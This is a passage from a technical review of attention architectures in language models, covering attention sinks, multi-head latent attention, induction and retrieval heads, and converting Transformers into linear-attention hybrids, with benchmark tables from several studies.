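| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can close for a particular head at a particular token, which is good evidence that the sink mainly serves to turn heads off. The sinks did little harm to retrieval within the trained length, since a smaller model scored 79.8 on RULER at 32,000 tokens with the gate and 79.5 without it. After the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the model scored 58.8 at that length with the gate and 31.7 without it.

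Gating doesn't remove sinks entirely. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), an end-of-text token inserted into a passage usually became the strongest sink with or without gates, but gates cut the attention it received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested models of about a million parameters and could not reproduce the large reduction, but those models may be too small to show it. They note that Kimi K3's global layers have such a gate.

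In gated models, attention weights are even less reliable evidence of what a head does, because a head can attend to the needle while its gate is closed. A head could then have a high induction or retrieval score but no effect, so ablation becomes more important.

Sinks can also vary from layer to layer in a hybrid. *Before Attention Sinks Form* counted a layer as having a sink if at least half its heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3.6-27B, where 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, layer 15 had a sink on 11 of 50 prompts, but the next full-attention layer had one on none of them. Layer 47 also had a sink on 11 prompts, and layer 51 on none.

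### Comparing Gemma 3 with Llama 3

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, compared Gemma-3-4B with Llama-3-8B, which has full attention in every layer. They hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 irrelevant sentences and measured the attention each of those sentences received as the model answered, averaged over all layers and heads. They call one of their plots an attention-sink diagnostic, but they didn't measure attention to the first token separately.

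With 20 or 50 sentences, Gemma attended most to those near the beginning and end. With 100, its attention changed abruptly at one point in the text. Llama's attention varied smoothly at all three lengths. Gemma found the code in all 30 trials, so the abrupt change did not stop it from retrieving the code.

The sliding window is a likely cause. Judging by the length of the study's longer prompts, 50 sentences are about 700 tokens and 100 are about 1,350, so only the longest prompt exceeds Gemma's 1,024-token window. In that prompt, 29 of the model's 34 layers are local and cannot attend to the earliest sentences. The average would therefore show a step even if the global heads behaved like Llama's.

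Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of layer type, because the two models also differ in size, training and tokenization. Plotting Gemma's local and global layers separately would be a better test, since the step should appear only in the local ones.

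## Multi-head latent attention: heads that share compressed keys and values

In multi-head latent attention (MLA), any head can still attend to any earlier token, but all the heads in a layer compute that token's keys and values from the same short vector. Whether the known types of attention head can form therefore depends on what information that vector retains.

DeepSeek introduced the design in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. Raschka lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Mistral 3 Large among the other models that use it.

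### A shared latent and a separate key for position

An MLA layer first compresses the residual-stream vector $h_j$ at each position into a shorter vector $c_j$, the latent. Head $n$ then computes its own key and value from the latent:

$$c_j = W_D h_j, \qquad k_j^{(n)} = W_K^{(n)} c_j, \qquad v_j^{(n)} = W_V^{(n)} c_j$$

In DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024), $h_j$ has 7,168 numbers and the latent has 512. Each layer has 128 heads, whose keys and values have 128 numbers each. The queries also pass through a compressed vector, but the model doesn't have to store it, so the formulas below treat that step as part of the query matrix.

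Rebuilding the keys of every past token at each generation step would be slow. The layer can avoid this because

$$q \cdot \left(W_K^{(n)} c_j\right) = \left(W_K^{(n)\top} q\right) \cdot c_j$$

A head can convert its query once and compare the result directly with the stored latents. McCormick (2025), in *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)*, calls the converted query a pattern vector. A similar shortcut works for the values. Each head averages the latents using its attention weights, then applies its value and output matrices to the result (*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, 2026).

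RoPE breaks the shortcut for keys. The rotation would come between the query and $W_K^{(n)}$, and it differs for every distance, so no single converted query would work for all past tokens. DeepSeek's solution, which Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, derive step by step, is to leave these keys unrotated and add a small rotary key, $r_j = W_R h_j$, that all the heads share. Each head has its own rotary query $\tilde{q}_i^{(n)}$. The attention score adds the two parts:

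$$z_{ij}^{(n)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{128 + 64}} \left[\, q_i^{(n)} \cdot k_j^{(n)} \;+\; \tilde{q}_i^{(n)\top} R_{j-i}\, r_j \right]$$

Here $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens, and 64 is the length of the rotary key.

The cache holds only the latent and the rotary key. In DeepSeek-V2 the latent is four times as wide as a head and the rotary key half as wide, so each token takes up 4.5 head widths per layer. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every head, which comes to 256 head widths with 128 heads. A head is 128 numbers wide in both V2 and V3, which gives

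$$512 + 64 = 576 \quad \text{against} \quad 2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$$

numbers per token and layer, a 57-fold saving. McCormick calculates that ordinary attention with V3's dimensions would need about 488 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic, MLA needs about 8.6 GB.

### What the heads in a layer can read

A head's four matrices affect the model only through two products, the matching matrix and the copying matrix. The matching matrix turns a pair of residual-stream vectors into an attention score, and the copying matrix turns the vector at an attended token into what the head adds to the residual stream. The table leaves out the scaling factor and normalization.

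| | Ordinary head with RoPE | MLA head |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$ | $W_Q^{(n)\top} W_K^{(n)} W_D + \tilde{W}_Q^{(n)\top} R_{j-i} W_R$ |
| Copying | $W_O W_V$ | $W_O^{(n)} W_V^{(n)} W_D$ |

Everything an MLA head reads from an earlier token passes through $W_D$ or $W_R$, which all heads in the layer share. Together, these matrices keep at most 576 of the 7,168 dimensions in V3's residual stream, whereas the 128 heads of an ordinary layer could together read all of them. If both matrices erase some information, no head in the MLA layer can attend based on it or copy it.

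Sharing compressed keys and values might make the heads more alike, as McCormick suggests. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, which measured how much the heads' matching matrices differ within a layer. In models with 2.5 billion parameters, diversity was 98.9% of the maximum in ordinary attention, 95.4% when groups of heads shared keys and values, and 86.2% when all heads shared a single key and value. Even in that extreme case, the heads stayed fairly distinct because they developed more varied queries. MLA also stores, in effect, one key per token, but the key is much wider, so MLA probably reduces diversity less. Applying the same measure to MLA heads would test this directly.

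Induction and retrieval scores still apply to each MLA head, and the separate rotary part makes some analysis easier. An ordinary RoPE head uses the same dimensions for content and position, but in an MLA head researchers can compute the rotary and non-rotary terms of the attention score separately.

Patching needs more care because replacing a latent changes the keys and values of all 128 heads at once. To test a single head, a researcher has to patch that head's rebuilt keys or values, which fast inference software that uses the shortcut never computes.

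### Induction through two bottlenecks

In the A B C A example, the previous-token head in the earlier layer can rely on the rotary part. If $W_R$ produces roughly the same vector at every position, a head whose rotary query is that vector rotated back by one position will favour the preceding token, whatever it is. Another head can favour the token two places back by rotating its query further, so heads can track different distances even though they share one rotary key.

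The head then copies A's identity to position 2, and this copy has to pass through the latent. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the vectors for the two tokens and $C_{\text{prev}}$ is the head's copying matrix, the vector at position 2 becomes roughly $x_B + C_{\text{prev}}\, x_A$. When the induction head at position 4 searches for A, the part of its score that comes from this label is

$$x_A^\top M_{\text{ind}}\, C_{\text{prev}}\, x_A$$

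where $M_{\text{ind}}$ is the content part of its matching matrix. For the circuit to work on any token, this expression must be large when the same token is on both sides and small when the tokens differ. A researcher can check that from the weights alone, at least in a small model.

A's identity is compressed twice, once in the previous-token head's layer and once in the induction head's layer. The second latent also has to keep B's identity, because that is what the induction head copies. Separate key and value matrices can still extract A's identity for the key and B's for the value. Gemma 4's global layers can't do this, since they use one vector as both key and value. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) got better results converting trained models to MLA when it compressed keys and values together rather than separately, which suggests that they draw on overlapping information.

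The induction head's match should depend little on the rotary part, because the earlier A can be at any distance. DeepSeek extended V3 to longer texts by adjusting only the rotary key, leaving the content term's formula unchanged. An experimenter could test this split between the rotary and content parts by zeroing the rotary key one layer at a time. This should destroy the previous-token pattern in the earlier layer, but in the later layer the induction head should keep most of its attention on B.

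The rotary part matters a great deal when nothing else supplies word order. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, trained models of 130 million parameters with MLA in every layer. Perplexity was 26.86 with the shared rotary key and 31.54 with no position encoding. A hybrid can avoid this loss because its recurrent layers can add information about the previous token to each token's representation. Kimi Linear, for example, is a hybrid with no position encoding in its MLA layers.

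### Five induction heads in layer 12

One study, *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026), looked for these heads in an MLA model and also probed the latent. The model has 114 million parameters, 24 layers and eight heads per layer. Its latent has 128 dimensions, a quarter of the width of the residual stream. The researchers trained the model on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and analysed the fine-tuned version.

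They scored all 192 heads on 50 story passages of 64 tokens each. The five heads they classified as induction heads were all in layer 12, with scores from 0.19 to 0.25. The three strongest previous-token heads were in layers 3, 10 and 2, with scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95. The paper's text places previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, which doesn't fit the one in layer 10. But all three come before layer 12, as the induction circuit requires.

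Five heads placed at random would all land in the same layer about once in 1.5 million tries, so the clustering in this model is real. S and colleagues suggest that the shared latent makes it efficient for induction heads to form in one layer, because each head needs matching keys and values. But an MLA head gets both from its own layer's latent whichever layer it is in, so that need alone doesn't explain why induction heads would share a layer.

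A better version of the argument is about the label, the preceding token's identity, which the latent must keep for induction to work. Once one layer's $W_D$ has learned to keep it, the other heads in that layer can use it without any further learning by $W_D$, whereas a head in another layer can use it only if that layer's $W_D$ learns to keep it too. If this is right, a probe for the preceding token should succeed much better on layer 12's latent than on those of nearby layers. S and colleagues probed for other properties, so the idea remains open.

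The study doesn't include an ordinary-attention model trained on the same data. S and colleagues contrast their result with the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found in several layers, but acknowledge that those models differed in size and training. They also trained only one MLA model, so a second run with a different random seed might spread the heads across more layers.

The scores are hard to interpret. A perfect induction head scores 1 on a repeated random string, and the best one in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.94. But many tokens in a 64-token story have no earlier occurrence to match, so if the average includes those positions, even a perfect head would score well below 1. Predictable phrasing in the stories could also inflate the scores. A quick test on repeated random tokens would solve both problems, and switching off the five heads would show whether the model needs them to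 continue a repetition.

The design may also differ slightly from DeepSeek's, because the paper's formula gives each head its own rotary key instead of one shared by all heads.

### Content and position in the latent

S and colleagues trained linear probes on the latent and on the full residual stream. These are the accuracies at layer 12, in percent.

| What the probe predicts | Latent | Residual stream |
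|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Part of speech | 89.1 | 97.5 |
| The token itself | 73.4 | 96.5 |
| The next token | 19.7 | 40.1 |
| Position in the passage, in 16 bins | 21.7 | 37.2 |

The table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the latent stores content and discards position. A probe on the latent predicts position more than three times as accurately as guessing, which would get 6.25%. Above chance, the latent keeps about half of the position information that a probe can read from the residual stream. It keeps roughly the same share for the next token, which counts as content.

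The perfect retention of characters may not mean much either. If only one token in ten is a character, always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The drop in token identity matters more for induction, because induction heads copy token identity. The latent kept 93.5% of the residual stream's accuracy on token identity in the first layer, 76% in layer 12 and 35% in layer 20.

Any compression of 512 numbers to 128 will lose some information. Probing a random 128-dimensional projection of the residual stream would show how selective the learned compression is. If the random projection kept more position and less content than the learned compression, the claim of a division between position and content would be much stronger.

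The estimate that the model uses 46% of the latent comes from the weights. S and colleagues counted how many of the largest singular values of $W_D$ account for 99% of the sum of squares. The average was 58.8 of 128, ranging from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. This count doesn't account for the activations that pass through the matrix. A direction with a small singular value can still carry a strong signal if the residual stream varies a lot along it, or if a head's key matrix amplifies it. Cutting the latent to 59 dimensions without retraining might therefore hurt the model more than the 46% suggests.

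The last experiment added noise to the embeddings of three early tokens and measured how much each layer's latent changed, giving more weight to cases where the right answer became less likely. Layer 15 scored highest, and layer 12 scored half as high. S and colleagues did not restore a clean latent to see whether the answer recovered, so they rightly call the measure correlational. The result provides no evidence for or against the induction heads in layer 12.

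### Matched models, but no head scores

MLA and ordinary attention are hard to compare fairly. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (Geens and Verhelst, 2025) reports that an MLA layer with V3's sizes has 174 million parameters and that an ordinary attention layer of the same width would have 470 million. To make the counts equal, Geens and Verhelst had to shrink the ordinary model's residual stream from 7,168 numbers to 4,363 and cut its heads from 128 to 77. A researcher can match the attention layers' width or their parameter count, and either choice could affect which heads form.

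O'Neill and colleagues trained both designs at four sizes on the same web text. The table gives their error in predicting held-out text.

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 2.903 | 2.901 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.530 | 2.564 |
| 2.5 billion | 2.389 | 2.392 |
| 6.3 billion | 2.319 | 2.377 |

MLA's prediction error was level at two model sizes and somewhat worse at the other two, while it used about a tenth of the cache. Its average score on five benchmarks was higher at 2.5 billion parameters (36.9 against 35.3) and lower at 6.3 billion (36.9 against 38.8). If the shared latent had badly damaged induction, the gap in prediction error would probably be larger, but prediction error is a crude measure of induction, and these models read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

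DeepSeek reported that MLA outperforms ordinary attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, since the compressed keys and values can only contain less information, and suspect that the separate rotary key is responsible. Results from Jha and Reagen's small models partly support this. MLA with a separate rotary key did as well as ordinary attention (26.86 against 26.89), while a version that used RoPE without a separate shared key did worse (27.72). Using a separate key for position therefore seems to keep compression from hurting performance, without making MLA better than ordinary attention.

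Jha and Reagen also recorded the entropy of attention in each layer, which is low when heads focus on few tokens. In the ordinary model, entropy fell sharply around layer 5 and only partly recovered, so the most focused attention was concentrated at one depth. The dip was milder in the MLA model with the shared rotary key. This is some evidence against the idea that a shared latent forces heads of one kind into a single layer, although a focused layer need not contain induction heads. The two models are close to the matched pair that the 114M study lacks, so it would be worth running the repeated-token test on them.

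### Heads in DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the R1 models

*Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* (McCormick, 2025) studies released MLA models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. For V3, McCormick computed the copying matrices of individual heads and measured how many dimensions each one uses. In layer 13, about 16 of the 128 heads would be almost unchanged if limited to half their dimensions. In layer 25, nearly every head's value and output matrices used their full capacity. When McCormick combined all the output matrices in a layer, Kimi K2 used fewer dimensions than V3. K2 has the same architecture but half as many heads, which may account for part of the difference.

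These measurements are of weights, so they don't show what any head does, but they could help narrow a search. For example, an induction head has to copy any token in the vocabulary, which should take many dimensions, so the restricted heads in layer 13 are poor candidates. Measuring their attention on repeated random tokens would test this.

Results on "DeepSeek R1" aren't necessarily evidence about MLA. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) identifies induction and retrieval heads in three models with R1 in their names, using Wu and colleagues' code for the retrieval heads. All three are distilled versions, which are smaller models fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, explain that the distilled versions start from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, whereas R1 itself starts from DeepSeek-V3. The heads in the study are therefore ordinary Llama and Qwen heads with further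 training.

The original R1 and V3 have hundreds of billions of parameters, so ablating them head by head takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model in the same family, would be a more practical place to start.

### Selection and compression in later DeepSeek models

With MLA alone, each head can attend to every earlier token. DeepSeek-V3.2 added a learned selector that gives each query a shortlist of 2,048 earlier tokens, which all the heads in a layer share. In induction, the model sees A again and predicts B, the token that followed A earlier. Over a long text, a head can attend to B only if the selector has shortlisted it, so the selector must do part of the matching. The selector removes nothing from texts shorter than the shortlist, so a standard induction test, which uses such texts, would miss its effect.

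When a head fails on a longer text, an experimenter can look for the cause by forcing the right token onto the shortlist. If the head then attends to that token, the selector caused the failure; otherwise, the problem is in how the head itself matches tokens.

DeepSeek-V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, which changes what an induction score measures. A head may put all its weight on an entry that contains B and several other tokens, and its attention weights alone can't show which of them it copies. Merging could make the labelling step easier, since an entry that covers both A and B already links them, much as a short convolution does. The head would then have to extract B from the mixture, and there would be no such link when A and B were in different entries. A fair test would repeat the same string at several offsets, so that an entry boundary sometimes falls between A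 and B.

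## Converting a trained Transformer, or giving it a separate copying module

When a model trains from scratch, its heads develop together with the rest of the architecture, so it is hard to tell whether another component could have done a head's job. Conversion makes this easier to test because the heads form before the architecture changes. A developer takes a full-attention Transformer that already has induction and retrieval heads, replaces most of its attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, and trains the result briefly. If retrieval then fails unless certain heads are kept, the replacements could not do what those heads did, at least with the training they received.

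### Choosing which attention layers to keep

In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 models into hybrids with linear attention in three quarters of the layers. They copied each attention layer's four matrices into a new recurrent layer and trained the new layer to reproduce the original's output. After choosing which attention layers to keep, they trained the assembled hybrid to match the original model's predictions (distillation), then trained it on longer texts. The procedure used 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of Qwen3's pretraining data.

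There are 1,184,040 ways to keep 7 of 28 layers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines the best choice as the one that performs best after the recovery training, but nobody can afford to run that training a million times. Chen and colleagues instead replaced one layer at a time and gave it the score

$$s_i = \frac{\max_j R_j - R_i}{\max_j C_j - C_i + \epsilon}$$

where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the model's recall and common-sense scores with layer $i$ replaced, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A layer scores high if replacing it hurts recall but not common sense.

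They compared this choice with the choices made by two other conversion methods, Jet-Nemotron and KL-LS, and by simple spacing rules. The last row of the table shows a purely recurrent conversion. Each needle score is an average over three tests.

| Attention layers kept in Qwen3-1.7B | Common sense | Needle, 32,000 tokens | Needle, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 58.5 | 99.9 | 38.6 |
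| Chen and colleagues' choice | 55.9 | 94.1 | 79.9 |
| Jet-Nemotron's choice | 55.0 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| KL-LS's choice | 55.3 | 72.8 | 58.3 |
| Evenly spaced | 54.0 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Evenly spaced in the upper half | 55.8 | 50.5 | 39.2 |
| None | 56.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Common-sense scores barely depend on the choice, and the model with no attention scores highest among the conversions. But retrieval scores at 32,000 tokens range from 2% to 94%.

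Keeping attention only in the upper half works badly, so retrieval seems to depend on something in the lower layers too. Five of the seven layers that Chen and colleagues kept are in the lower half. Layers 21 and 25 are the only ones that all three selection methods chose.

Chen and colleagues also removed RoPE from the attention layers they kept and added it to the recurrent layers. Leaving RoPE in the attention layers made almost no difference at 4,000 tokens but cut the needle score at 128,000 tokens from 79.9 to 19.7. Heads that learned to match with RoPE can therefore match without it after a little more training. The labelling half of the induction circuit probably moved to the recurrent layers, because attention without position encoding is poorly suited to labelling and these hybrids have no short convolution. Removing RoPE from the recurrent layers lowered the score at 4,000 tokens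 from 95.9 to 82.3, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Layers that back each other up

If two layers can do the same job, as some can in Qwen3.5-9B, replacing either one alone does little harm, so a method that scores layers one at a time may wrongly discard both.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, therefore chose all the layers together. They gave each layer both its original attention and a trained linear replacement, mixed by a gate $\alpha_l$ between 0 and 1:

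$$H_l = \alpha_l H_l^{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha_l) H_l^{\text{linear}}$$

They froze everything except the gates and trained the gates on texts with hidden passkeys. The training loss penalised both departures from the original model's activations and the sum of the gate values, so a gate stayed high only where linear attention could not replace the original attention. The layers with the highest gate values kept their original attention.

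The 1.7B model converted this way scored 94.4 on the hardest of three needle tests at 128,000 tokens, compared with 67.4 for the one-at-a-time method of Chen and colleagues, 16.4 for even spacing and 9.4 for KL-LS's choice. In versions with RoPE in every layer, the same selection methods had common-sense averages between 61.8 and 62.9.

The advantage of joint selection is less certain than it appears from these figures. In the 0.6B model, the one-at-a-time method scored higher on the same test, 57.2 to 45.6. Chen and colleagues' own 1.7B conversion scored only 44.8 on this test, so details other than the selection method can also shift the result by 20 points.

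### Ten heads out of 512

Choosing whole layers to keep is coarse, because most heads in a layer may have little to do with retrieval. For retrieval-aware distillation, Bick and colleagues chose individual heads instead. They switched off each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and ranked them by how much this hurt performance on a dictionary-lookup test. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with state-space heads and trained the hybrid on 12 billion tokens.

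| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup | SWDE | MMLU | Retrieval average, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 95.8% |
| 512 (original) | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 100% |

With 2% of the heads, the hybrid reached 95% of the original's average on retrieval tasks. Dictionary lookup, the task used to select the heads, raises that average. With ten heads, the hybrid closed 85% of the gap on the web-page test SWDE but only 43% on MMLU. It matched the original on knowledge tasks with any number of heads, including none.

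The choice of which heads to keep matters more than the number kept. Keeping all 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 recovered 82.1% of the retrieval average, compared with 95.5% for all 96 in layers 4, 9 and 14. The original model's two most important heads are in layers 9 and 4.

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to select which attention heads to keep. They changed the hidden answer in a prompt and looked for heads whose output on the changed prompt pushed the model away from the right answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, they kept a quarter of the heads and replaced the others with Gated DeltaNet heads. Single-needle accuracy within the model's trained length was 98.7% with heads selected by patching and 85.6% with the same quarter of heads kept in every layer. At 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, the scores were 81.7% and 62.6%. The selection used the same kinds of needle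 test as the evaluation, which favours the patching method.

The heads selected by patching are mostly in the upper third of the network, whereas Chen and colleagues kept mostly lower layers of the same model. Patching compares two runs that differ only in the answer. A head that labels the answer with the key next to it does the same thing in both runs, so patching mostly misses it. Replacing a whole layer removes the labels its heads add, so that test can detect them. Tan and colleagues' hybrid still retrieves well with recurrent heads in most of the lower positions, so recurrent heads can probably do the labelling, helped by their short convolution and RoPE.

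In Bick and colleagues' hybrid with 20 attention heads, some retrieval work also moved to a recurrent head. When they switched off recurrent head 22 in layer 9, lookup accuracy fell to 1.6%. The attention head it replaced was not among the model's 40 most important heads, so the recurrent head seems to have acquired a new role. It might be summarizing each dictionary entry or helping to build the query, and patching could be used to find out which. Shrinking the recurrent state from 64 to 8 numbers per channel also lowered lookup accuracy, from 99.3% to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%, even with the same 20 attention heads.

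### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax attempted a conversion at a much larger scale while developing M2, which has 230 billion parameters. It tried to turn a partly trained full-attention model into a sliding-window hybrid, but abandoned this and released M2 with full attention in every layer. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, was a hybrid with linear attention.

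In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's pretraining, attributes the failure to retrieval and induction heads that formed early in pretraining and that further training could hardly change. Sun writes that keeping full attention for those heads would help, but that finding all of them is nearly impossible. The account includes no measurements of heads. The timing is plausible, since Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first few billion tokens.

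The company later published benchmark scores in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, several queries, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several queries, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |

These figures are milder than the early descriptions. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), which relays MiniMax's findings, describes every variant as performing extremely poorly on agent tasks and long contexts. In the published results, the hybrid scored 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, compared with 54.7 for full attention. The hybrid did better than full attention on one simulated customer-service test and much worse on another.

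The table also complicates the explanation. If the local windows were much shorter than 32,000 tokens, which the report doesn't specify, cutting the range of most retrieval heads should have hurt performance at that length too. Enough of them must have kept the range needed for 32,000 tokens. The later training may also have mainly changed the local layers, as it did in Liu and colleagues' sliding-window hybrids, instead of improving the remaining global heads.

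Sun was pessimistic about finding the heads, whereas Bick and colleagues succeeded with ten. But M2 has 2,976 heads. If 3% to 6% of them are relevant, the share that Wu and colleagues found in smaller models, there would be about 90 to 180 to find. MiniMax also needed the model to connect several facts over long agent sessions. Bick and colleagues tested only models below 3 billion parameters, and they caution that such multi-step retrieval may rely on heads that a dictionary test doesn't find. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax chose a new sparse attention mechanism for its next series, M3.

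### Converting to multi-head latent attention

Conversion to MLA keeps every head and compresses what the heads read. Two methods for doing this are TransMLA and MHA2MLA, which *Towards Economical Inference* introduced. The basic step stacks the key and value matrices of all the heads in a layer and factorises the result:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_K \\ W_V \end{pmatrix} \approx U\, W_D$$

The matrix $W_D$ produces the shared latent, and the rows of $U$ rebuild each head's keys and values. If the latent is wide enough, the factorisation is exact and, ignoring RoPE, no head changes. In models where groups of heads already share keys and values, a latent wide enough for exact factorisation takes up no more space than the existing cache.

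A narrower latent puts individual heads at risk, because the standard factorisation discards the directions that contribute least to the stacked matrices as a whole, even if one head depends on them. Retrieval heads are a small minority, so a compression that is accurate on average could still damage them.

RoPE creates another risk, because MLA rotates only a small separate part of each key. MHA2MLA keeps the rotation in the dimension pairs that matter most to attention scores and removes it from the others. The labelling step could fail if the conversion removes rotation from the fastest-rotating pairs, which previous-token heads use in Gemma 7B.

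Converted models would be ideal for checking this, since every head has an exact counterpart in the original. Researchers could run the repeated-token and needle tests before conversion, right after it, and again after retraining. No such comparison seems to have been published.

### A copying module next to the output layer

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave copying a part of its own. Their module sits beside the output layer and points to an earlier position in the text. Two learned matrices turn the final layer's vectors into a query for the current position $t$ and a key for each position $\tau$ up to it. The module converts the match scores into weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$ with a softmax, then adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token:

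$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t:\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau), \qquad p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the output layer's ordinary prediction, and $\lambda_t$ sets how much the model relies on copying. The output layer turns on copying by giving probability to a special copy token. The module can turn it off by putting its weight on a learned sink when nothing in the text is worth copying. Training uses only next-token prediction, with no examples marked for copying.

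In the contract example, "Halvorsen" has just appeared for the second time and "Marine" should come next. The module has to point to the earlier "Marine", and it computes the key for that position from the vector there. The query can match that key only if the vector already encodes that "Halvorsen" came before. The module can therefore replace the matching and copying done by an induction head, but the layers below it still have to add the information about the preceding token to the vector.

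Local layers can do that, which may explain why the module helps sliding-window models most. Godey and Artzi trained 1.7B-parameter models with and without the module on 4,000-token texts, and tested needle retrieval at 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Layers below the module | Needle accuracy without it | Needle accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Three sliding-window layers per full-attention layer | 58.2% | 83.6% |
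| Sliding windows only (256 tokens) | 14.3% | 99.4% |

They also counted induction heads in the 1.7B models, using a random 64-token string repeated once and a minimum induction score of 0.3. Models with the copying module had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in models without it, but they copied better. On repeated strings, the full-attention and hybrid models with the module predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length. The full-attention model without it did worse than uniform guessing when the two copies totalled 2,048 tokens, well within its training length.

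Induction heads therefore seem to form partly because the ordinary Transformer has no direct way to copy, since training produces fewer of them when the model has a copying module. Godey and Artzi attribute the ordinary Transformer's disadvantage to its output layer, which is much narrower than the vocabulary and so passes back only a small part of the training signal. In their 135M models, it lost more than 99% of the signal's size. Two experiments support this explanation. Stopping the copying module from sending its own training signal to the layers below removed most of the benefit. The module also didn't help at all in models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is smaller than the width of the output layer. Lack of access to distant text can't explain the disadvantage, because full-attention models already have that access.

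The head count is weaker evidence, because Godey and Artzi didn't report switching off the remaining induction heads. The module can only change the next token's probabilities, so the model may still need induction heads to bring earlier tokens into the residual stream for further computation. If so, switching off the remaining four should hurt performance more on a task that uses a retrieved fact as an intermediate step than on plain repetition. Counting induction heads in the byte-level models would test whether the module reduces their number even where it doesn't improve the model.
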